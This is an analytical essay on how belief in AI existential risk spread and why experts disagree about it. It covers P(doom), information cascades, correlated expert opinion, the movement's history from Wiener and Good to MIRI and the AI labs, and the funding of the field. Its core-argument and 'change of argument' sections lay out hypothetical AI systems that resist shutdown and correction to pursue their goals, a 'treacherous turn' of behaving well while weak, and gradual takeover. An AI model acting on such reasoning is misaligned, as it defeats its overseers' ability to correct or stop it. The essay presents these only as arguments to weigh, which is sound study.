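# How belief in AI existential risk spread, and why experts disagree about it

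## The belief, and three ways it could have spread

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence leads to human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Around 2000, only a few people on internet mailing lists took the idea seriously. By 2026, heads of leading AI laboratories, winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) and several governments did too. Hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other experts with similar credentials remain sceptical and put the chance near zero.

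Why people believe in AI existential risk is a separate question from how large the risk is. The evidence on why people believe in it includes who came to the view, in what order and from whom, and how other groups of people answered when asked about it.

### Existential risk and P(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half is harder to apply. Whether it covers a world governed for ever by AI systems, in which everyone lived comfortably, depends on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. Definitions differ, for instance, over whether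 the loss is of potential or of expected value, and over whether to judge by the final outcome or by how the prospects looked at the time.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There is no standard way to estimate it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) collect figures from well-known people that range from 0 to 99.9%, and they warn that many of these people give no time frame and that "doom" means different things to different speakers. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne separate four meanings: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control that leaves private life fairly free. They count only the first three as existential, and they look ahead a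 few thousand years. Scenarios for how the catastrophe would happen also differ. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) contrasts older scenarios, in which AI systems seize control quickly, with newer ones, in which people lose influence gradually without a takeover.

Two people with the same beliefs can quote very different probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work) this century. If someone does, she sees a 25% chance that AI systems permanently take control before the century ends, and she thinks that in 40% of those cases nobody survives. Her probability of a takeover by 2100 is therefore 20%, and her probability of extinction by 2100 is 8%. Ben holds exactly the same beliefs. If Ana quotes her 25% for a takeover given AGI, and Ben quotes his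 8% for extinction, they seem to disagree by a factor of three. People can also quote the same number and disagree. If two people both say "10%", but one means extinction by 2100 and the other means any permanent loss of control, ever, the first is much more worried.

People also often do not say whether their estimate assumes efforts to prevent the disaster. Someone may say 50% for a world that makes no such effort and 15% for the world as it is. Differences in wording can change an answer from 25% to 8%, but they cannot explain the whole spread of estimates, from less than 0.01% to 99.9%.

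### The core argument

In its shortest complete form the argument has four steps.

1. Developers will probably build AI systems more capable than people at planning, research, persuasion and the other skills that give people power over their surroundings.
2. Nobody knows how to specify, or reliably train into a system, exactly the goals people would want it to have. Some of these systems will therefore pursue something else.
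3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference. The name for this claim is instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means.
4. Such systems will therefore have reason to resist correction and, being more capable, will succeed. People lose control and do not get it back.

A system set to maximise a firm's profits cannot do so once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no malice or survival instinct.

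Cappelen and colleagues reduce all this to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four ways people might survive, each with its own difficulty. Science may hit a barrier, but money and talent are pouring into AI and capabilities keep rising. Humanity may ban the research, though every competitor in a race would have to stop. Powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, but scarce resources and people's own plans to control AI give them reasons for conflict. Finally, people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have dangerous goals, but oversight of arbitrarily powerful systems would have to be arbitrarily reliable.

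Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom) by taking the four safeguards in order and asking how likely each one is to fail if those before it have failed. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so these probabilities are multiplied. As an illustration, a person who gives each safeguard an even chance of holding arrives at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A person who gives each one a 90% chance of holding arrives at 0.01%, and a person who gives each only 10% arrives at 66%. The last two estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,000, although the failure probabilities behind them differ by only a factor of nine at each step. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not neutral, since starting from survival puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. The sceptic could reasonably reply that the burden belongs with whoever predicts something unprecedented.

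Sceptics probably reject the third step, from capability to power-seeking, most often, though nobody seems to have made a proper count. Many also doubt the first step, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argues that enlarging today's language models will not produce AGI. But Cappelen and colleagues note that such objections bear more on the next few decades than on the next few thousand years. To deny the danger altogether, and not just argue that it is far off, a sceptic has to explain why very capable systems would remain usable as tools. The crux (the question whose answer would change minds) is then whether such systems will have stable, long-range goals of their own. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have such goals, and for those it is hard to escape.

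### Three explanations of agreement

If many people accept this argument, they may have weighed the same reasons and evidence and found them good (shared arguments). They may have adopted the belief from people they trust, admire or work with (social transmission). Or the agreement may be a selection effect, produced by who joins a group, who stays, whom it hires and who answers its surveys. These three explanations predict different things.

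| What to look for | Shared arguments | Social transmission | Selection effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders reach the view without contact with believers? | Often | Rarely | Some do, and then join |
| Does exposure to the arguments move people? | Yes, whoever presents them | Mainly when a trusted person presents them | Little; the receptive already leaned that way |
| Does belief follow social ties? | Only as far as ties carry the arguments | Yes, and people change their minds after joining | Yes, but people held the view before joining |
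| Do estimates shrink in a wider sample? | Only if the wider sample knows the arguments less well | Yes, outside the network | Yes |

None of these tests is conclusive. People usually get an essay from someone whose opinion of it they know, so the effect of its arguments is hard to separate from that person's influence. If the arguments fail to persuade, they may be weak, or the audience may have heard them years ago and already adjusted. The last row is the easiest to misread. If computer scientists in general report lower estimates than specialists in AI safety, selection would explain the gap, but so would a difference in knowledge. Knowing when people changed their minds is more informative than knowing what they believe at one time, and an experiment that randomly assigns people to read the arguments is more informative still.

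All three can also apply to one person. A student might read an essay on AI risk because a friend recommended it, find it convincing, and take a job in the field. Her classmates who were not convinced work in other fields, so surveys of safety researchers don't include them.

The same explanations apply to sceptics. A doctoral student may come to dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction because an adviser does. People who think that building AI might kill everyone have a reason not to build it, so a survey of those who do may undercount the worried. Sceptics may also have examined the argument and found a flaw in it.

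### Epistemic communities and information cascades

Political scientists call a group that combines shared reasoning with social ties an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, describes it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, their own tests of valid knowledge, and a policy project. His cases include the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. Governments turn to such groups when they face uncertainty, often after a shock.

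Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from whole professions. Economists share training but not a common cause, whereas Keynesian economists may share both. By the same reasoning, AI researchers are a profession. The AI safety community, the overlapping network of researchers, funders and organisations that formed around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, comes closer to his definition of an epistemic community. It did not fully meet that definition in 2000, because no policymaker was asking for its advice.

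Two of Haas's claims are in tension. He holds that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. But he also observes that their institutional ties and informal networks give moral support to beliefs that the wider society finds marginal, and make members less likely to recant. Both claims could be true of the same group, so continued membership doesn't show that the evidence is still good. It is also uncertain how much the concept can explain. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had not evolved much since 1992 and that most research focused narrowly on groups of scientists, in single case studies.

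People with no ties can also come to agree if they can see one another's conclusions. In an information cascade, each person sensibly sets aside their own judgement because of what earlier people chose. For example, ten researchers might take turns saying whether a new argument about AI is sound. Beforehand, it is as likely to be sound as not. Each has studied it alone, and each private verdict has a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two found the argument sound and say so. The third found a flaw, but she can work out that both earlier speakers had favourable verdicts. Two verdicts outweigh one, so she also says "sound", and the others learn nothing from her answer about her own verdict. The fourth speaker is in the same position, as is everyone after him, so all ten call the argument sound on the basis of two private verdicts.

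The chance that the first two speakers are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third speaker is in the same position as the first. A speaker who faces a tie goes with his own verdict. In a long enough queue, the group gets stuck on the wrong answer one time in five. If 100 such people voted secretly instead, the majority would fail to find the right answer less than one time in a thousand.

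Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence that one strong public fact can reverse them. They also depend on people passing on verdicts without reasons. If the third researcher had described the flaw, the others could have checked it. Exchanging bare P(doom) figures is therefore riskier than exchanging arguments. Cascades can spread scepticism as well as belief. A worried researcher who hears two respected colleagues laugh at the idea may keep quiet, and the next person will count three sceptics.

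### How much agreement is worth

The loss can be put in numbers. Take n equally reliable opinions, each with an error of the same variance v, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two people. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the opinions cuts the variance to v/n. If people tend to err in the same direction, part of the error survives the averaging. Adding up the variances and covariances, as in the derivation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), gives the average a variance of (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number of opinions is the number of unrelated opinions that would do equally well:

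effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.1, 100 experts count as about 9 independent ones, and at r = 0.3 they count as about 3. Adding more experts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. In an example from *Phantom Evidence* (2026), where r = 0.1, both 100 and 1,000 observations count as about ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same limit of 1/r.

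Nobody knows r for AI risk, because measuring it would require knowing how wrong each expert is, and whether the catastrophe will happen is not yet settled. The formula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated, which is surely false of a field made up of schools and friendship groups. If the 100 experts instead form two groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, the effective number rises from about 3 to more than 6. Agreement across communities that do not share teachers, funders or reading lists is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of experts in one community.

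The effective number also has a technical limit. It describes the precision of an average, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it need not cap the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose that with probability 0.1 everyone copies a single source, and otherwise everyone judges alone, with each judgement right two times in three. The effective number for 100 people is then about nine, but their majority is right about 97% of the time, while the majority of nine independent people would be right about 86% of the time. A majority's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether people always influence each other a little or occasionally all copy one source.

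Even people who never influence one another can have correlated opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods make them right together and wrong together. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and were looking at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels everyone's opinion rests on one body of evidence. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of "independent", and which one applies depends on such things as the evidence people perceive in common.

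So even if the belief spread through shared arguments, the most flattering of the three explanations, we can't count each believer as independent evidence for it. If 100 people read the same four-step argument and accept it, the argument is unlikely to contain an obvious blunder, because 100 people have checked it. But their agreement doesn't amount to 100 pieces of evidence that its premises are true.

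None of this shows that the belief is false. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Germ theory is no less true when someone believes it only because a teacher said so. But a belief's origin can affect how strongly agreement supports it. Someone who has judged the argument for AI risk step by step has no reason to revise that judgement on learning that its supporters all know one another. Someone who cannot judge the argument, and relies instead on the number of eminent supporters, should give that number less weight. The same applies to anyone reassured by the number of eminent sceptics.

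Philosophers disagree about how much less an opinion counts when it echoes someone else's. Alvin Goldman warned novices against simply siding with the majority when experts disagree, partly because he thought opinions that merely echo one another add nothing. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's advice is often right but the principle behind it does not hold in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that people who defer usually choose whom to defer to. If a thousand careful people, free to follow anyone, have settled on the same expert, their choice is some evidence that she is reliable, even if none of them has examined the question. It is much weaker evidence if they had only one expert to choose from, or would have followed her whatever she said.

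## From mailing lists to the founding of the AI laboratories

### Early warnings

Long before anyone organised around the idea, several eminent scientists wrote that machines might take control of the world. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists more than a dozen such ideas from between 1863 and 1993.

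These thinkers did not all reach the worry separately. The writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would become the dominant beings on the planet and that people should destroy them first. Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he made his prediction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people had laughed off Butler's predictions. The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, where they played chess and talked about intelligent machines, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The agreement between Turing, Wiener and Good is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. But Wiener and Good each worked out how control might be lost, which people who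 merely repeat a belief rarely do.

Wiener's argument was mainly about speed. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, and they can't do that if it acts faster than they can follow. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since it could not learn from real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener's argument does not require a machine that is more intelligent than people in general.

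In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Barrat traces the idea to Good's interest in neural networks, and Muehlhauser finds an early version in a 1959 essay.

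Good's 1965 paper was mostly hopeful. It opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In its most famous sentence, Good called that machine the last invention people need ever make. Barrat points out that those who quote the sentence often leave out the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1970 Good was asking for an association to discuss safeguards. He doubted that people could switch the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

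Good's argument was part of the later movement from the beginning. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that brought the idea to many people online. Wiener's argument seems to have reached the movement much later. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, by then the movement's most prolific writer, still said he knew of no major existing works to cite. In *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* (2013), posted on the forum LessWrong, Sinick was "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's paper and the forum's own discussions. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, credits the speculation of the twentieth century with a "profound influence on later thinkers". That description fits Good better than Wiener. Wiener's case is better evidence that people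 can reach the worry without contact with believers.

The legal scholar Richard Posner may also have reached the concern independently. His 2004 book on catastrophes discussed the risk at length, and *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a later judgement from within the movement that his analysis "appears to be intellectually independent". His main fear also differed from the movement's. He worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species.

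The early warnings show that the idea can occur to able people with little prompting, but not what share of the people who had it found it convincing. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline called it a "cherry picked set" that left out the sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, the commenter answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. Good himself had quoted one doubter, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when people could have children instead. Many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level machines within a few decades but showed little interest in the danger.

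### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

In the 1990s a community formed around the worry. The Extropians mailing list, launched in 1991, was a meeting place for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Its members included Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky, then a teenager with no formal education beyond school. The investor Peter Thiel also posted in the early discussions. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later published first came up on the list. But subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

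The belief first spread partly through written arguments. Yudkowsky read Vinge's claim that prediction breaks down once there are minds greater than ours, and immediately decided that this would be his life's work. Muehlhauser, who later ran the organisation that Yudkowsky founded, had a similar reaction to Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, before he had heard of transhumanism. Both stories support the explanation from shared arguments, but they come from two of the people whom the arguments affected most. Readers who were not persuaded did not go on to lead institutes, and few of them wrote about their reaction.

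In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, and 13 did, including Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought another commenter had underestimated how different AI would be from people, and began a long essay on how to build a "friendly" superintelligence. In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, he discussed the idea of an AI safety organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. In July the three founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around the same time Yudkowsky started a second mailing list, SL4. Thiel gave the institute $100,000 in 2006.

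In its first years, the Singularity Institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording it kept until 2007. Its founders intended to build such a machine even though they thought it might be catastrophic. The institute later summed up the danger as "Indifference, Not Malice": an AI system might take the scarce resources people need to survive and use them for something else.

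Bostrom took the idea into universities. In 1997 he asked whether philosophers could work out anything about a superintelligence's motives, and whether its designers could make it benevolent. In 2003 he published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. He became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and also advised the Singularity Institute. As late as 2012, these were the only two major institutes in the world that worked largely on existential risk. They were on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but their leading figures had met on the same mailing list, so they were not entirely separate sources of concern.

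Hanson launched the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on reasoning, cognitive bias and AI. Those posts became the starting material for LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, a network devoted to better reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted to teach people to reason because humanity might get only one attempt at building superintelligence, in which case it would have to think correctly in advance and couldn't learn from its failures. The community's agreement about AI risk is hard to interpret because Yudkowsky taught its members how to judge arguments and was also the main source of the argument they agreed with.

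Hanson is the best evidence that belonging to the network did not determine a person's conclusions. He was on the Extropians list from 1991 and hosted Yudkowsky's writing, but he never accepted that one AI system would suddenly leap ahead of the rest. The two debated this at length in 2008.

The community was still tiny then. Katja Grace, who later led surveys of AI researchers, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2008 because she was trying to work out the best use of her life and wanted a clearer account of his plan. Shortly afterwards she met a handful of its members in the San Francisco Bay Area, and one of them argued strongly that she should put AI ahead of climate change. In 2009 she stayed with them for a few months, still not very convinced, and spent much of the time arguing. There seemed to be about twenty of them in the area, with many more commenting online. She also went to the fourth Singularity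 Summit, a yearly conference where the Singularity Institute presented its ideas to technologists and entrepreneurs. By 2014 she thought it fairly plausible that AI risk was the most important problem to work on, and co-founded a research project to find out more.

All three explanations fit parts of her story. She was already looking for a cause (selection), she heard the case from people she lived among (social transmission), and it took about five years of argument to persuade her (shared arguments). Someone who was only copying her friends would probably have been persuaded sooner. But this is her own recollection, and people tend to remember their reasons for a belief better than they remember who was around them at the time.

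### The laboratories

DeepMind began in 2010, when the community was not much larger than the one Grace had visited. Thiel was by then a main funder of the early safety organisations, as was the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn in the years around DeepMind's founding. DeepMind and the community were also in contact later. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, sat on a panel at a 2016 conference in Oxford for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, he avoided the question by joking that there would be time to finish a doctorate. By 2019 DeepMind's safety team was giving feedback on essays about the case for AI risk. These contacts came too late to show what motivated the founders in 2010.

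In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which organised a decade of work at the two institutes, much of it previously unpublished, into a single argument. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke publicly about the danger that year. In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, where Grace noticed that more people, and more prominent ones, had become interested. OpenAI was founded that December with the support of Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Musk was also a major funder of AI safety work in these years.

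Bostrom's book and the rapid progress in machine learning could each have led the donors to found the laboratory. The order of events is consistent with the book having persuaded them, and Musk gave money to both sides. But anyone watching the progress in machine learning could have become more interested in AI, and more worried about it, without Bostrom's influence. Separating the two influences would require knowing what the founders believed before 2014.

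Anthropic is linked to the earlier arguments through people who had worked on them. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), so he had at least examined the arguments closely. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Garfinkel credits that paper with describing the safety problems in terms that AI researchers recognised. Paul Christiano, whose work on gradual forms of the risk became influential, left OpenAI at about the same time and started the Alignment Research Center.

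The number of specialists stayed small throughout this period. Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. Philanthropic money and recruitment later enlarged that number.

### Did company heads invent the risk as publicity?

People were warning about the danger of AI before today's well-known AI companies existed, which rules out the popular theory that the heads of those companies made it up to advertise their products. Wiener and Good published warnings in the 1960s. The Singularity Institute began ten years before DeepMind and fifteen before OpenAI, and the people Grace stayed with in 2009 had no well-known AI company to promote.

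A better version of the theory is that companies later found the belief useful. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the idea of existential risk back to Wiener, so he does not think companies invented it. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and crowd out debate about other harms, such as hiring software that discriminates against women and racial minorities. One of his examples is American limits on chip exports, which he thinks are mostly about competition with China but are treated as a safety measure because of talk of an AI arms race.

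Companies in particular might benefit from the belief that AI poses an existential risk. A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and large firms may be able to afford strict safety rules that would ruin small ones. But a firm that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulators to restrict it and customers to avoid it. Which effect is larger probably varies by firm. These benefits can at most explain why a company repeats and amplifies the belief, not why people with nothing to sell held it in 1965 or 2000. An executive who profits from expressing the belief may still be sincere, and what a company gives up for safety is better evidence of sincerity than what it says.

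Critics also ask why anyone who believed in the danger would build the technology. But people were combining that belief with support for building AI long before the companies existed. In 1965 I. J. Good thought that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive, and the Singularity Institute later set out to build a friendly one. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that people should press on anyway, because only a more capable civilisation could survive future plagues, asteroids and other disasters. So building AI is not good evidence that a person secretly disbelieves in the risk, although anyone who stands to grow rich from AI has a motive to accept the argument for building it.

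### A change of argument

As the belief spread, the main argument for it changed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of the argument in *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend), capabilities rise in a sudden jump, and existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

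Without the jump, no single system is likely to get far enough ahead to overpower all the others, and engineers can learn from their mistakes. Bostrom's book warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and rebels once it is strong. If progress is gradual, less capable systems should attempt this earlier and get caught, giving people a warning.

Christiano and Grace kept the alignment problem but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In their version, companies and governments gradually hand over more of the economy to AI systems whose goals are not quite what people wanted, and human values slowly lose their influence on the future. This requires AI systems as a whole to become more capable than people, but no single system has to get ahead of the others. An objection is that people would notice the faults and fix them while the systems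 were still weak. One reader of Adamczewski's essay replied that faults are easier to notice than to fix, and that people may keep using a faulty system because it is still useful. Other writers left out alignment and pointed to misuse of AI, wars between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski found the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and thought the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

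Garfinkel's criticisms help explain why the older argument lost support. In the paperclip story, somebody obtains a superintelligent machine and then types in a goal. In machine learning, engineers generally give feedback on a system's behaviour from the start, while it is becoming capable. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle to specify, but engineers have trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to write down exact rules for either task.

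In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel also questioned an inference often drawn from instrumental convergence, that because most possible goals would make a powerful system dangerous, the systems people build will probably be dangerous. He answered that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Likewise, how likely AI systems are to be dangerous depends on whether the process that produces them favours safe ones.

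Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, describes a field that had become more concerned that training might not give a system the goals its designers intended, and less concerned about machines that rewrite themselves. A system can earn good feedback for the wrong reasons, and the difference may show only when it meets a situation that its training did not cover. This partly answers Garfinkel's point about faces and helicopters. Training can produce subtle behaviour, but good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal lies behind it.

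### When a conclusion outlives its first argument

Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's reasons for its interest in AI change while the interest itself stays constant. He said members should treat this as a warning sign and check for motivated reasoning. Ngo raised the same concern after a conference where he counted at least six distinct arguments for the importance of AI safety. He called their variety weak evidence against their quality.

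But a conclusion can be right even if the first argument for it was wrong. Many Victorian reformers wanted sewers because they thought foul air caused cholera. The sewers worked anyway, because cholera spreads through contaminated water. Ngo offers a comparison that he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have given at least four reasons to worry about one. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about which was best, but their overall concern would still have been reasonable.

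A change of argument counts against a conclusion only if the change is more likely when the conclusion is false than when it is true. Suppose that a field studying a real danger has a 70% chance of replacing its main argument within a decade, and a field studying an imaginary one has a 90% chance. Someone who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should lower that to about 44% after seeing the change. If the two chances were equal, the change should not affect their estimate. Ngo thought the change in arguments should lower people's confidence slightly. One person who replied to him, a participant since the early days, thought the arguments had changed no more than one would expect if the danger were real.

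He also disputed that the reasons were new. He said early writers had worried about flawed human values and about competition between AI systems, but had written less about them. Wiener's work supports this. Five years before Good's famous paper, Wiener described a machine that learns from war games and wins on points at its country's expense, which is a failure of machine-learning training. So part of the "new" argument is among the oldest in the field, although hardly anyone in the movement was using Wiener's version of it in 2000.

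New evidence would be the best defence against the charge of drift, but Garfinkel doubted that there had been enough of it. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a public question-and-answer session after the interview, he remarked that people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and that some had. Machine learning had already largely overtaken older approaches to AI when *Superintelligence* came out. He concluded that something had gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs. He wasn't sure what, but he suspected that too much deference might be one cause. Another participant recalled the kind of hearsay that starts an information cascade. In 2016 and 2017, people interpreted brief, cryptic remarks at third hand, and for a time they were excited because "people at OpenAI" expected human-level AI soon, though nobody could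 say which people or how soon.

Outside criticism might have corrected such errors, but there was little of it. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* states, "We have no good critics". Many sceptical experts in machine learning thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they did not take the time to refute them. This was also a weakness in the sceptics' position, because their confidence did not rest on a detailed examination of the case.

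The conclusion may also have changed. Garfinkel recalled that between about 2017 and 2020 people in his circle became less sure of a sudden jump and less gloomy overall. If so, their confidence fell when the argument weakened, as it should have. The participant who remembered the cryptic remarks had the impression instead that few individuals had changed their minds, and that a younger generation with a background in machine learning had brought other views. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers he named, corrected him, saying that Shah and others had come from different areas of computing and moved into machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach.

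Turnover of this kind can change a field's arguments even if everyone in it reasons well. Ngo suggested that some people entered the field because of the original arguments, came to disagree with them, and worked out new ones. Those who rejected the original arguments and found no replacement had little reason to stay. The people who remain then all accept the conclusion, but for different reasons than the founders.

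## How funding, forums and career programmes built a community

In 2018 Garfinkel put the number of specialists in the field at fewer than a hundred. By 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers, 600 of them technical, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*. The two counts may define the field differently, but most people who now work on AI safety clearly joined after the main arguments had been published. Many came through courses, fellowships and grants that donors had set up to enlarge the field.

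Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social side of technology, kept meeting members of this group at AI events when she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that they were tightly clustered but not mainstream. After the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into the field in 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, decided to study what would follow.

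*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and her colleagues, appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to produce and check its knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues started from the people and projects that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had funded. They then examined the community's web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that each of these both produces knowledge and builds the community, so that moral convictions and factual claims about AI reinforce each other. The study describes these practices but does not measure how many people each one persuaded.

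### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes a voting system in which established members' votes count for more. The Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that working on alignment for a living is not enough to gain admission.

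These rules keep out careless writing and help explain why discussion on both sites is unusually detailed. They may also keep out unfamiliar views, because a sceptic who joins has to win over people who mostly accept the argument before her votes carry much weight. LessWrong's members are also alike in other ways, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. More than half work in computing, two-thirds are atheists, and 64% are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results.

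80,000 Hours, a career service from the effective altruism movement, advises people who want to act on the argument. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, it has had more than ten million readers and led to over 3,000 significant changes of career plan. About 80% of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known donor, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Career advice also influences what sort of person joins. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* criticises the service's podcast for favouring researchers over people who start organisations, and the culture around it for prizing the "lone genius".

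Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon give people a reason to hurry. A student who expects it in two years rather than thirty may join a safety organisation now instead of finishing a doctorate first. Short forecasts can also weaken outside checks. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the community has its own polling organisations, which supply journalists and policymakers with figures on how many people fear AI.

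Research papers turn a general worry into problems that a newcomer can work on. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, attracted so many students that some academics who study language processing took it up to meet the demand for supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the area, joked about the reasons in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Someone can join such a project out of interest without having a view on extinction.

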